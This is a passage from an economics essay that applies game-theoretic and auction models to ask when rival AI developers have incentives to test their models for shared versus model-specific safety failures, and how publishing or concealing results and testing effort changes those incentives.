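| 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | Neither tests |

When the prior risk is between about 0.53 and 0.71, each firm wants to test only if the other does. At 0.6, each firm gains 0.125 if both test, but a firm that tests alone loses 0.1. Neither firm wants to free ride, but both could still fail to test because neither trusts the other to do so. A credible promise to test from one firm would lead the other to test as well, whereas at a prior risk of 0.4 the same promise would give the other a reason to stop testing.

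*Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* reports an experiment that gives this pattern some support. The experimenters promised some participants free information at a later stage. Participants who began with no reason to favour either possibility bought less information of their own, while those who leaned towards one at the start bought more.

### Matching a rival's caution

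A rival's testing can also make a firm's own testing more valuable when the rival publishes nothing. This happens when the firm's best decision depends on what the rival will do, and that depends on what the rival learned from its tests.

Hellwig and Veldkamp (2006), in *Knowing What Others Know*, analysed this for a large population, and a version with two firms is easier to follow. Let θ be the unknown severity of a shared risk, measured from what everyone expected, so that its average is 0. Its variance is 1. Firm i chooses a level of caution aᵢ, such as how long to delay a release or how tightly to restrict it, and its rival chooses aⱼ. Firm i wants its caution to be close to

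(1 − r)θ + r·aⱼ,

and it loses the square of the distance. If r is zero, the firm cares only about the true risk. If r is positive, it also wants to be about as cautious as its rival, and if r is negative, it wants to be less cautious when its rival is more so.

If the rival has learned nothing, it chooses the caution that suits the average risk, which is 0, so the firm's target is (1 − r)θ. A firm that doesn't know θ loses the variance of this target, so learning θ is worth (1 − r)². If the rival has learned θ and expects the firm to have done the same, it sets its caution equal to θ. The firm's target is then θ, and learning it is worth 1.

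| r | Value of learning θ, if the rival is uninformed | Value, if the rival is informed and expects the firm to be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 1 |

When r is 0.5 and learning costs between 0.25 and 1, either both firms learn or neither does. When r is −0.5 and the cost is between 1 and 2.25, exactly one firm learns. *Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp, 2012) proves the corresponding result for positive r in a large population, where everyone learning and no one learning are both equilibria if the cost is between (1 − r)² and 1.

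An informed rival's caution rises and falls with the true risk. This adds to the uncertainty of a firm that wants to match its rival, because misjudging the risk now also puts it out of step with the rival. For a firm that wants to do the opposite of its rival, uncertainty about the risk and uncertainty about the rival partly cancel out. If the risk turns out to be severe, the firm has reason to be careful, but its rival's caution makes carelessness more profitable.

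With only two firms, the rival may also know that the firm has learned nothing. It then sets its caution at (1 − r)θ instead of θ, which is a weaker response to the risk when r is positive and a stronger one when r is negative. Either way, the firm's target varies less than before, and learning is worth (1 − r²)² to the firm, or about 0.56 whether r is 0.5 or −0.5. The range of costs at which both firms or neither will learn therefore narrows to between 0.25 and 0.56. But the rival's learning still makes the firm's own more valuable when r is positive and less valuable when r is negative.

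### What would make r positive or negative

For an AI developer, r would be positive if being less careful than the rest of the industry led to a penalty. A court or regulator might judge a firm's precautions by comparing them with its rivals'. Customers might also forgive a failure that every product has but leave a firm that released something its competitors had held back.

The sign would be negative if a developer gained by releasing a model when its rivals don't. A firm that has the market to itself for some months may win customers who stay, even if it later has to withdraw the model. It then gives up more by being cautious when its rivals are cautious too.

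The release decision can include both cases. Suppose the prior risk is 0.2, at which an untested model is worth releasing, and the risk is still shared, but neither firm sees the other's results before it acts. If the rival doesn't test, it releases its model, and the firm's own test is worth 0.30. If the rival tests, it holds its model back whenever it finds a failure, and the firm may then be the only one to release an unsafe model.

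| Extra effect of releasing an unsafe model alone | Value of own test, if the rival doesn't test | Value of own test, if the rival tests in private |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gain of 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

With the penalty and a test cost of 0.35, each firm tests only if it expects the other to. If both test, each releases an unsafe model 5% of the time instead of 20%. But each firm's expected payoff is 0.40 if neither tests and 0.31 if both do, so the firms have little reason to help each other reach the safer outcome. With the gain and a test cost of 0.2, exactly one firm tests, even though it publishes nothing the other could use.

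If the rival published its result, that would outweigh the penalty, because the firm could hold back whenever the rival found a failure and would no longer risk being alone. The firm's own test would then be worth only 0.075. So a penalty for falling behind the industry encourages every developer to test, but mainly when they can't see each other's results in time.

*Coordination Incentives for Information Acquisition with a Finite Set of Players* (Jiménez, 2010) gives the range of r for two standard kinds of competition. If two firms choose how much to produce, r lies between −0.5 and 0. If they set prices for products that differ somewhat, it lies between 0.5 and 1. Holding back a release resembles cutting production, which would suggest a negative r. But neither model includes a court or a regulator, and the uncertainty in both is about demand, so they are only a rough guide to how developers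 respond to a safety risk.

### Learning what others already know

A developer can also choose which facts to learn. Hellwig and Veldkamp compare this choice to reading a newspaper. If everyone else has read the first ten pages, someone who has read only nine can use the tenth both to learn about the world and to predict what the others will do. The eleventh page, which nobody else has read, helps them only to learn about the world.

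When r is positive, a small piece of information that rivals already have is worth 1/(1 − r)² times as much as an equally precise piece that they don't, or four times as much at r = 0.5. A developer that fears being out of step therefore has a strong reason to run the tests its rivals run and a weak one to look for failures that nobody has studied. This may leave the industry with the same gaps in its testing. When r is negative, developers prefer to differ, and together they may test for more kinds of failure.

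Something similar happens when an outside body, such as a government institute, publishes results for free. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) models a large population whose members receive public information and then decide how much private research to do. Whenever the equilibrium is unique, more public information leads to less private research. If r is zero, the drop in private research exactly offsets the added public information, and everyone ends up knowing as much as before.

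If r is positive, total knowledge falls. Suppose r is 0.5 and each firm's private research explains half of the remaining uncertainty about its target. One more unit of public information then displaces three units of private research. If r is −0.5, it displaces only about 0.7, so total knowledge rises. (Ui measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty.)

The firms can know less in total without being worse off, because they also spend less on research. Ui finds that if they had been doing a lot of research, these savings make public information beneficial. But a society that bears most of the harm from an unsafe model would give the savings less weight than the lost knowledge.

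Firms may also give too much weight to what they read. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want to act alike and who overreact to a public announcement because they know that everyone has heard it. Better public information always helps if they have no useful private information, but it can do harm if they do. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) finds a similar harm in networks with a core and a periphery, where the core overreacts to a noisy announcement and its neighbours have to follow. An industry in which many small firms follow a few large developers somewhat resembles such a network. A misleading clean result on a prominent evaluation could spread through it even if many firms had private reasons for doubt.

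### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

The free-riding calculation assumes that developers serve separate markets and publish all their findings. Leading AI developers compete for many of the same customers, so each has a reason to withhold some findings that would help its rivals. When developers do publish, they often leave out details that a rival would need to repeat the test, so a rival's work replaces only part of a firm's own. Secrecy can even help in some cases. Heidhues, Rady and Strack found in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* that when everyone sees the results, the players in their model stop experimenting as soon as a player working alone would, and that keeping results private can ease this free-riding problem.

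The prediction that either every firm or no firm will learn depends on learning being all or nothing. If firms can adjust their private research a little at a time, Hellwig and Veldkamp find a single equilibrium, even when r is positive. Ui's model allows more flexible learning and can have several equilibria, but only if r is above one half. Developers can adjust how many evaluators they hire and how much computing power they give them, so for routine testing a gradual response seems more likely than a sudden collapse. Evaluations with a large fixed cost, such as building a secure laboratory or setting up a trial with human participants, are closer to the all-or-nothing case.

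Models with large populations are also a poor fit for an industry with a few leading firms. Jiménez studied two players who each see how much the other has learned and can learn a little more or less. For moderate values of r, the results agree with Hellwig and Veldkamp's. When r is high enough, each player's learning becomes a substitute for the other's, even though the players want to match each other. The rival then hardly acts on what it knows, because it is mainly trying to stay close to the firm, and the firm can stay close to the rival by learning less. By Jiménez's formula, this change happens at an r of about 0.76 if each player's research already explains half of the variation in the risk. Very strong pressure to follow the industry could therefore discourage testing.

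The other prediction, that firms which want to differ will learn less when their rivals learn more, can fail if one firm cares much less about the risk itself. Yang (2018), in *Relevant Decision Problems and Value of Information*, considers two players who can't see how much the other has learned. Suppose one developer bears most of the harm from its failures, while the other bears little and mainly wants to release when its rival holds back. When the second firm learns that the risk is high, it expects the first to hold back, so it becomes less cautious. Knowing the risk is then more valuable to the first firm, because a high risk also means a less cautious rival. A careful developer may therefore test more when an opportunistic rival is well informed.

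Each rival's knowledge also matters more when there are few rivals. In Denti's (2016) model, players can learn about each other's information as well as about the world. Players who want to coordinate have a strong incentive to find out what the others know, but this incentive weakens as the number of players grows. A leading developer with three or four serious competitors would have reason to try to find out what they have learned, though that effort may not reveal anything new about the risk.

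All these models assume that firms calculate correctly. In *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, Szkup and Trevino (2025) tested a two-player version in the laboratory. Participants saw a public signal, chose how precise a private signal to buy, and then tried to pick a number close to both the truth and the other player's number. As the theory predicts, they bought less private information when the public signal was better. But many bought more than they should have, even after gaining experience. They also bought too much when they played alone, so the presence of another player was not the cause.

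Participants also gave their private information too much weight when another player was involved. This barely reduced their earnings, while overspending on information reduced them considerably. Szkup and Trevino suggest that public information may crowd out private learning less sharply than economists have feared. If evaluators at AI companies have the same tendencies, developers would duplicate more of each other's tests than the free-riding calculation implies. In the running example that would be an improvement, because the pair gains from the second test that neither firm wants to pay for. However, the laboratory participants paid for the extra information themselves, whereas evaluators at a company have to get their budget from someone else.

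## Dividing effort between shared risks and the quality of one's own model

When a developer's evaluators have time for only one project, published results give them a reason to leave testing for a shared failure to others. They may have a second reason even if nobody publishes. Rivals who sell to the same customers hold back their releases when they find a failure, so a developer's earnings from a release depend on what its rivals' tests have found.

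### One market and private results

Choi and colleagues work out what two firms earn when both wait, test their own models and keep the results to themselves. Each firm releases its model after a null result. If both release, they split the market, and each earns half the profit from a safe model or bears half the liability from an unsafe one. A firm that is alone on the market earns 1 or loses L. If the later period has a weight of 1, a firm's expected payoff is

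½·P(both safe) + P(only own safe)·s − P(only own unsafe)·(1 − β)L/2 − P(both unsafe)·(1 − β)L·s,

where s = β + (1 − β)/2. This is the share of the market that the firm can expect when its rival's model is unsafe. The rival finds the failure with probability β and stays out, and otherwise it takes half. With a detection rate β of 0.75, s is 0.875. The table applies the formula to a prior risk of 0.4 and a liability of 2.

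| Models | Payoff in this case | Contribution, if risks are independent | Contribution, if risks are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 0.50 | 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.18 | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Only own safe | 0.875 | 0.24 × 0.875 = 0.21 | 0 |
| Only own unsafe | −0.25 | 0.24 × −0.25 = −0.06 | 0 |
| Both unsafe | −0.4375 | 0.16 × −0.4375 = −0.07 | 0.40 × −0.4375 = −0.175 |
| Total | | 0.26 | 0.125 |

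A firm that released without testing would lose 0.13 on average in the independent case and 0.40 in the identical case, so without a test it would hold back and earn nothing. The test is therefore worth 0.26 in the independent case and 0.125 in the identical case. If the test costs 0.2, the firm tests for a failure specific to its own model but not for a shared one. A monopolist would value each test at 0.4.

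Most of the gap comes from the cases where the firm is alone on the market. When the risks are independent, this happens 21% of the time, and the firm's model is then no more likely to be unsafe than at any other release. Being alone adds 0.12 to its payoff, and sharing the market adds 0.14. When the risks are identical, the firm is alone only 7.5% of the time, and always because its rival found a failure that the firm's own test missed. Being alone then lowers its payoff by 0.15, while sharing the market adds 0.275. Economists call this kind of loss the winner's curse, after bidders who win an auction because they overestimated the object's value the most.

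Ordinary competition explains the rest of the gap. When firms' models tend to be safe at the same time, the firms are on the market together more often, so the firm's average market share when it releases falls from 65% to 55%. That alone would lower the value of the test from 0.26 to about 0.22. The other 0.10 or so of the drop comes from the winner's curse, in which the firm gets half the market when its model is safe and 87.5% when its model is unsafe.

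Between these extremes, the value of the test falls linearly as the risk correlation rises. It drops below the test's cost of 0.2 at a correlation of about 0.44, which is also the threshold for holding back after a rival's failure. The two coincide because being alone is worth nothing on average at that correlation, which leaves the firm with half of the monopolist's 0.4, and this happens to equal the test's cost. The correlations between leading models' errors on general and safety questions range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which includes this threshold. For firms that published their results and sold in separate markets, the threshold was 0.81.

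More rivals make the problem worse. If three firms test and split the market equally, a test is worth 0.19 when the risks are independent and 0.05 when they are identical. With five firms and identical risks, a firm that released after every null result would lose money even if the test were free, because it would too often release what another firm had already rejected.

### When the firm would release anyway

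When the prior risk is lower, the firm would release without a test, and the winner's curse then has the opposite effect on its choice. The table assumes that the firm has exactly one rival, and that the rival tests.

| Prior risk λ | Value of the test, if risks are independent | Value of the test, if risks are identical | Firm without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Releases |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.26 | Releases |
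| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.22 | Releases only if risks are independent |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.125 | Holds back |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.03 | Holds back |

At a prior risk of 0.2 and a test cost of 0.2, the firm tests for the shared failure but not for the failure specific to its own model. Its rival's test increases the firm's loss from an unsafe release, and the firm's own test helps it avoid that loss. At a prior risk of 0.4, the firm can avoid the loss without paying for a test by staying out, and it would face the winner's curse only if it tested.

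The switch comes at a prior risk of about 0.27. Competition therefore shifts a developer's effort away from shared risks when it already considers them serious enough to stop a release. A developer that thinks a shared failure is possible but unlikely has more reason to look for it than for an equally likely failure of its own model.

### What bidders choose to learn

These figures apply when a developer faces only one kind of risk, but developers face both at once and have to choose which to learn about. The closest formal treatment of that choice comes from auction theory. In *Information Choice in Auctions* (Bobkova, 2024), bidders can learn about features of an object that matter equally to everyone or about features that matter only to them. A firm bidding to take over another company, for instance, could study what the company is worth on its own or how well its research would fit with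 the firm's.

Bobkova's 2021 working paper of the same title sets out the simplest version. Two bidders each value the object at the sum of a common component and a private one. Each bidder studies one component without seeing which one the other chose. The two kinds of study are equally informative, so a buyer facing a fixed price would not care which one to do. The bidders then compete in a second-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

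Suppose both bidders plan to study the common component, but one secretly studies its private component instead. It keeps the same bidding rule, so equally good news leads to an equally high bid.

The bidder still wins half the time, because each bid is as likely as before to be high or low. When it wins, the object is also worth as much to it on average as before. It wins more often when its private component is high and less often when the common component is high, and these two effects cancel exactly.

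But the switch lowers the price the bidder pays. Two bidders who study the same thing tend to make similar bids, so the winner pays nearly as much as it offered. Independent bids are further apart, and the losing bid, which sets the price, is lower on average. The switch is therefore profitable, so bidders do not study the common component in any symmetric equilibrium.

In Bobkova's uniform example, each component is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a bidder who studies a component learns its exact value. If both bidders learn the common component, each bids that value plus one half, the average of the private component it doesn't know. The bids are identical, so the winner pays what it expects the object to be worth, and each bidder expects a profit of 0. If one bidder learns its private component instead and still bids what it learned plus one half, it wins half the time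 and pays 5/6 on average for an object worth 1 on average, so its expected profit is 1/12. With the best possible bids, it would be 1/8. If both learn their private components, each expects a profit of 1/6.

The object also goes to the bidder who values it more, which raises its average value to the winner from 1 to 7/6. The seller collects 5/6 on average, down from the 1 it would collect if the bidders knew the same thing and so bid away their profits.

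The incentive to learn private information is weaker than this suggests. Once the rival has learned its own private component, a bidder's expected payoff is 1/6 whichever component it learns. When the common component has two possible values, Bobkova (2024, online appendix) also finds an equilibrium in which one bidder studies the common component and the other studies its private one. With more than two bidders, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to study their private component, but Bobkova needs extra assumptions to rule out an equilibrium in which everyone studies the common component.

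The result also depends on the two kinds of study being equally informative. If the common component is easier to learn about and one bidder studies its private component, the other will prefer to study the common one, because it gets a better estimate and the bids are still independent. Cost has the same effect. In the 2021 paper, the bidders can't both settle on private information when a given level of accuracy costs less for the common component. Shared AI failures may well be cheaper to study, since a developer can adapt published methods and datasets but has to build most tests of its own product itself.

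### When it pays to know what the rival knows

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so each bidder wants to win by as little as possible. In the uniform example, bidders who know their private component x would each bid (1 + x)/2 and have an expected payoff of 1/6, the same as before.

If a bidder can learn its rival's private component instead of its own, it knows the rival's bid and can offer slightly more. It always wins an object worth 1 on average and pays about 3/4, so its expected profit is 1/4. The equilibrium in which both bidders learn their own private components therefore no longer holds. In a second-price auction, spying on the rival doesn't help, because a bidder's own bid doesn't set the price it pays. Its expected profit would be only 1/8, less than it gets from studying its own component.

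Bobkova's published paper finds that when bidders can divide their attention more finely, they learn more about private components and less about common ones in a second-price auction than in a first-price one. But a first-price auction can also encourage private learning. In an example in the appendix, two bidders know only about the common component, and each can pay 0.5 to learn about its private component as well. Before subtracting that cost, learning would raise a bidder's payoff by 0.499 in the second-price auction and by about 0.52 in the first-price auction, so it is worth paying for only in the first-price auction.

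A developer that rushes a release bears the consequences of its own haste, much as the winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid. It therefore gains from knowing how little it needs to rush to stay ahead. This gives it a reason to spend effort finding out what rivals plan and what they have found, though it may learn nothing from this about whether its own model is safe.

### When both study the common component after all

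Brinkman, Wellman and Page (2014), in *Signal Structure and Strategic Information Acquisition*, find more room for common learning. In their "private versus common" game, two bidders again compete in a second-price auction. A common attribute affects the object's value to both bidders, and a private attribute affects its value to only one. Each attribute is good or bad with equal probability. The object is worth 1 to a bidder if both attributes are good, 0 if neither is, c if only the common one is, and p if only the private one is.

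Each bidder can observe one noisy signal, which is right with probability a. Unlike Bobkova's bidders, they see which attribute the other chose to observe, though they don't see the result. What they do depends on how much more the common attribute matters, c − p, and on the accuracy of the signals:

| Importance of the common attribute, c − p | What the bidders observe in equilibrium | Range when a = 0.75 |
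|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | At least one observes its private attribute | Below 0 |
| Between 0 and (2a − 1)² | One observes the common attribute, the other its private one | 0 to 0.25 |
| Above (2a − 1)² | Both observe the common attribute | Above 0.25 |

The accuracy of the signals matters because bidders who observe the same attribute make a profit only when their signals disagree. If both signals are good, the bidders make the same high bid and compete the profit away, but if only one is good, the bidder who received it wins at a low price. Noisy signals disagree often, so it can be worthwhile for both bidders to observe the common attribute. They both do so whenever c − p is above 0.04 if the accuracy is 0.6, but only when c − p is above 0.64 if the accuracy is 0.9.

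Bidders who both observe the common attribute therefore earn more as their signal improves, but only until it is right about 74% of the time, after which their profits fall. If the common signal has that accuracy and the two attributes are equally important, both bidders will still observe the common one as long as their private signals are right less than about 65% of the time. Likewise, a developer that can learn little about its own model's quality before release may study a shared risk instead.

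In the release example, a perfect test raises the value of testing for an identical risk from 0.125 to 0.30, because no firm releases what its rival has rejected and the winner's curse disappears. Testing for an independent risk is worth 0.42, so a firm would pay 0.2 for either test. In the auction, better shared knowledge raises the price that the winner pays, but a developer pays no such price, so a more accurate test for a shared failure prevents more losses without this offsetting effect.

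Brinkman and colleagues also ask which of two common attributes bidders will observe if there are no private ones. They had expected the two bidders to choose different attributes, since the bidders would then learn more between them. Bidders do this when one good attribute is nearly as valuable as two. But if the object is worth something only when both attributes are good, both bidders observe the same one unless their observations are perfectly accurate. At an accuracy of 0.75, each bidder's expected profit is 0.0375 if they observe the same attribute and 0.031 if they observe different ones.

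This case is close to the problem of shared AI risks, because a model with either of two dangerous failures is unsafe to release. In the auction, bidders in this case leave one of the attributes unexamined. Developers might likewise leave a second shared failure unexamined, although they would have less reason than bidders to want their results to disagree, since disagreement would mean that one of them had released an unsafe model.

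### Splitting a budget when others' choices are visible

In both auction models, bidders choose what to learn at the same time, but AI developers release models one after another, and each can see what its predecessors did. *Two-Dimensional Information Acquisition in Social Learning* (Bobkova and Mass, 2023) studies a long line of people who each guess a weighted sum of a common component and a component specific to them. Each person sees all the earlier guesses and then divides a fixed learning budget between the two components.

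The more the earlier guesses reveal about the common component, the less a newcomer gains by studying it. If each unit of effort spent on the common component leaves one less for the newcomer's own, the gain eventually becomes too small to justify the effort. From then on, everyone studies only their own component, and knowledge of the common one stops growing.

In a simple case, everyone has one unit of effort to divide, cares equally about the two components and starts out equally uncertain about both. Knowledge is measured by precision, which is one divided by the variance. Each component starts with a precision of 1, and a unit of effort adds 1. If each person can see everything that earlier people learned, the first puts half a unit into the common component, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. As more people take a turn, their total effort on it approaches one unit,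 which a single person could have put in alone. The variance of the common component therefore never falls below half its starting value.

If each person's own component has a weight of only 0.2, the total rises to seven units. That is a large improvement, but the total stays fixed no matter how many people it is divided among.

People learn more slowly if they see only one another's guesses, because they can't tell whether a high guess reflects good news about the common component or about the guesser's own component. But they reach the same limit. In this model, publishing detailed findings would therefore speed up learning about a shared risk without increasing how much everyone eventually knows.

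The limit disappears only if a developer can learn a little about the common component without learning any less about its own. Some safety work may come close to this. For instance, a developer could use tools for inspecting its model's behaviour both to improve the product and to look for failures that other models share. With such tools, developers could continue some research on shared risks even after they had lost the incentive to do any that took effort away from their products.

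The order in which people act also matters when their interests differ. Suppose, in the same example, that one person's own component has a weight of 0.2 and everyone else's has a weight of 0.6. If the person who cares most about the common component goes first, that person spends the whole unit on it, nobody else adds anything, and its precision ends at 2. If that person goes second, the first person spends 0.2 units on the common component, the second adds a full unit, and the precision reaches 2.2. Similarly, an early and thorough study by a cautious developer could discourage its rivals from adding anything. But Bobkova and Mass show that the person who cares most about the common component should sometimes go first if effort can't move between the two components at a constant rate.

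### Whether anyone should release

Bobkova calls learning about the common component wasteful because it doesn't help decide who should get the object. Somebody always gets it, and the common component is worth the same to everyone. The second-price auction is therefore efficient because it steers bidders towards private information. The waste can be modest even when both bidders ignore their private attributes. In Brinkman and colleagues' game, with c at 0.9, p at 0.5 and signals that are right 80% of the time, assigning the object at random still achieves 93% of the value that a private signal would allow.

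With AI models, the main decision may be whether anyone should release at all, and the shared risk matters most to that decision. Suppose two developers share a 0.4 risk of failure, and a safe model earns either 1.3 or 0.7, depending on its quality, with equal probability. If both study quality, they learn which model is better, but even a good model has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1.3 − 0.8 = −0.02. Neither should release, so what they learned is worth nothing. If both instead test for the shared failure and pool their results, their joint payoff is 0.55 before costs.

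When the shared risk is low, learning about quality can be worth more to the developers than learning about the risk. At a risk of 0.05, they would release even without testing. Knowing which model is better adds 0.14 to their joint payoff, compared with 0.09 from two pooled safety tests. But the 0.09 counts only the developers' liability of 2 for an unsafe release. If the total harm from an unsafe release is 8, the safety tests prevent an expected harm of about 0.38. Shifting effort towards quality could then benefit the developers but be a poor choice for everyone else.

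Effort that a developer takes away from shared risks may go into speed rather than the quality of its own model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Faster development could leave less time to evaluate both the shared risks and the model's quality.

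In the auction, bidders who study the same thing lose their profits to the seller. When a developer releases a model that its rival has secretly rejected, however, nobody gains what the developer loses, and users or the public may be harmed as well.

More testing for a shared risk does not always make releases safer if the results stay private. At an identical risk of 0.4, an untested firm stays out of the market. If only one firm tests, an unsafe model reaches the public 10% of the time. If both test privately, at least one releases an unsafe model 17.5% of the time, because either firm can miss the failure. The firms' joint payoff before costs is also lower, at 0.25 compared with 0.40 when only one tests. If they pooled the results of the same two tests, the rate of unsafe releases would fall to 2.5%.

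At an identical risk of 0.2, a firm that had not tested its model would release it, and the second private test lowers the chance of an unsafe release from 20% to about 9%. Getting developers to put more effort into shared risks is therefore most valuable when they would otherwise release untested models or when they will share their findings with one another.

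## What changes when rivals can see each other's testing effort

A developer can see whether a rival releases a model, but often can't see what the rival's testing found. It can sometimes judge how much testing was done from the rival's hiring, contractors or published reports. Economists call learning overt if rivals can observe its extent before they act, and covert if they can't.

How hard a rival looked matters a great deal when it publishes a null result, but makes little difference when it publishes a failure. If the two models share an identical risk of 0.4, a null result lowers it to 0.14 when the rival's tests detect 75% of failures, but only to 0.33 when they detect 25%.

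### What a release reveals

Now suppose that the rival publishes nothing, and the developer sees only that it has released its model. The firms sell in separate markets. A rival with a liability of 2 would not release an untested model at a risk of 0.4, so its release would prove that it had tested. But a rival that bears only a quarter of the harm would release without testing, and the developer may not know which kind of rival it faces. If the rival tests with probability q and releases unless it finds a failure, the risk after its release is

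0.4(1 − 0.75q) / (1 − 0.3q).

The table gives three cases. It assumes that the developer's own test and the rival's have independent errors.

| What the developer knows about the rival that released | Estimated risk | Best choice without own test | Value of own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tested | 0.14 | Release | 0.21 |
| It didn't test | 0.40 | Hold back | 0.40 |
| It tests half the time | 0.29 | Release | 0.44 |

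In the last case, the estimated risk is below the release threshold of one third, so a developer that doesn't test would release its model after its rival does. Yet there is a 59% chance that the rival didn't test either. The rival needs to test only a third of the time for its release to lead the other developer to release too.

At a test cost of 0.2, the developer would run its own test in all three cases, so it would gain nothing from finding out whether the rival had tested. At a cost of 0.45, it would never test. If it couldn't tell whether the rival had tested, it would follow the rival's release anyway, with an expected payoff of 0.12. If it could tell, it would follow only tested releases, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.24. Seeing a rival's testing effort can therefore be valuable even if the findings stay secret.

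The mistake can also spread. A third developer that sees two releases and treats them as independent evidence would put the risk at 0.21, but if the second firm merely copied the first, the estimate should still be 0.29.

A rival's decision to hold back is harder to interpret, because the rival may have found a danger or may not have tested at all. Suppose a rival with a liability of 2 tests half the time and otherwise keeps its model off the market. When it holds back, the developer's estimate of the risk rises from 0.4 to 0.54. The developer's own test is then worth 0.19, slightly less than it costs, so the developer doesn't test. If the developer could see that the rival hadn't tested, its estimate would return to 0.4 and it would test. If it could see that the rival had tested before holding back, it would know its own model was unsafe.

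All of this evidence is weaker when failures are only partly shared. A release by a rival that certainly tested is as informative as a published null result, so it lowers the developer's risk estimate below its threshold if the risk correlation is above 0.26. If the rival tests only half the time, the correlation has to be above 0.63. Measured correlations between leading models' errors are roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which is between these two figures. If serious failures are correlated to a similar degree, a developer that can't test should follow a rival only when it has good reason to believe that the rival tested.

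### Testing in order to be seen

When firms share a market, visible testing can also change what a rival does. Suppose two firms share the same risk of 0.3, a test costs 0.3, results stay private, and both firms decide whether to release at the same time. If neither tests, both release, and each expects a payoff of 0.05. A firm that secretly tested while its rival released would expect 0.275 before paying for the test. The gain of 0.225 is less than the cost of the test.

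A rival that can see the firm testing must account for the winner's curse. Releasing without a test would now lose the rival 0.175 on average, and its own test would be worth only 0.22, less than the 0.3 it costs, so the rival does best to stay out. The firm that tested then has the market to itself and expects to earn 0.55, or 0.25 after paying for the test. The chance that an unsafe model reaches the public falls from 30% to 7.5%.

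This result is still possible when testing is secret, since the rival might stay out just because it expects the firm to test. But secrecy also allows an equilibrium in which nobody tests, and visible effort removes it. Hurkens and Vulkan find that secret learning can add equilibria when players move in sequence, although in other settings it may leave fewer.

Visible testing can also attract a competitor. Suppose the risk is 0.4, a test costs 0.2, and the rival can wait to see whether the firm releases. A firm that tests and then has the market to itself expects 0.4 before costs. If the rival sees the test, the firm's release reassures it, and it enters too. If it enters quickly enough to take half the market, the firm expects only 0.2, which just covers the test. The firm would then rather hide its effort, provided that the rival, without seeing the effort, would think the chance that the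 firm had tested was less than one in three. If the firm can't hide its effort, it may decide not to test.

### Open and secret research in auctions

Companies bidding for an oil tract can easily see each other's exploratory drilling, much as rival AI developers might see each other's testing. *Information Acquisition in Auctions* (Hernando-Veciana, 2006) uses the oil example to explain why visible research is a strategic choice. Research can improve a bidder's own decisions even if nobody else sees it, but it can change rivals' bids only if they know about it.

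According to Bobkova, Hausch and Li (1991) found that bidders whose values are independent of one another have the same incentive to learn in first-price and second-price auctions if they learn in secret, but different incentives if they learn openly.

In a simple example of this, two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One bidder has learned its value, and the other is deciding whether to learn its own.

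| Auction | Value of learning in secret | Value of learning openly |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| First-price | 0.04 | 0.10 |

In the second-price auction, each bidder's best bid is its own estimate of the object's value, whatever its rival knows. Learning therefore raises the second bidder's expected profit from 1/8 to 1/6 whether or not its rival can see it learn. In the first-price auction, a bidder that secretly skips its research also expects a profit of 1/8. But if its rival knows it is uninformed, the rival can rule out very low bids from the uninformed bidder and bids higher over most of its own range of values. The uninformed bidder's expected profit then falls to 1/16, so a bidder gains more from learning when its rival can see whether it has learned.

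According to Bobkova's summary, Persico (2000) found that when bidders learn in secret and their values tend to be high or low together, they learn more in a first-price auction than in a second-price one. As with spying on a rival, a first-price bidder gains from knowing more about what the others will offer.

Hernando-Veciana studies learning about the common component of an item's value separately from learning about the private component. In each case, at least three bidders choose how precisely to learn, see one another's choices, and then compete. They bid either in a sealed auction, where each submits one bid, or in an open auction, where the price rises and they watch one another drop out. The winner pays the highest losing bid in both.

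When one bidder visibly learns more about the common component, its rivals face a stronger winner's curse, because a low bid from a well-informed competitor is worse news. They also have more reason to fear losing, which economists call the loser's curse, because a high bid from that competitor is better news. Hernando-Veciana finds that the net effect can either raise or lower rivals' bids.

The two formats differ because, in the open auction, a rival left facing the informed bidder knows whom it is bidding against. In the sealed auction, the competing bid may come from someone less informed, so the loser's curse is weaker. Rivals therefore raise their bids less, or lower them more, and the informed bidder gains more from its research. Sealed bids encourage more learning about the common component when rivals can see that learning. With enough bidders, open auctions encourage more learning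 about private components. The published version, *Information acquisition in auctions* (Hernando-Veciana, 2009), claims only that the formats may differ in this way.

AI developers who release models without knowing their rivals' plans resemble bidders in a sealed-bid auction, while those who can watch one another withdraw are closer to bidders in an open auction. By this analogy, seeing rivals withdraw could reduce a developer's incentive to visibly study shared risks. The analogy is loose. Hernando-Veciana assumes that bidders' signals are independent because each concerns a different part of the common value. This assumption fits developers studying different shared failures better than developers looking for the same one.

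### Research and the amount each firm produces

*Secret information acquisition in Cournot markets* (Hauk and Hurkens, 2001) finds that firms learn less when they research in secret than when each firm sees how much its rivals have researched before setting its output. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts.

A standard two-firm example shows why. The price falls by one for each unit of total output, demand has a variance of 1, and each firm's research explains half of that variance, with independent errors. Raising the explained portion to 60% increases one firm's expected profit by 0.016 if it does so secretly and by 0.019 if its rival sees the change. The rival expects the better-informed firm to expand more when demand is strong, so it expands less when its own research indicates strong demand, leaving more of the market to the better-informed firm.

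The difference grows as firms learn more, but it can be modest. For example, if research costs rise with the square of the share explained, and firms would stop at 50% when their research is secret, they would continue to about 56% when it is visible.

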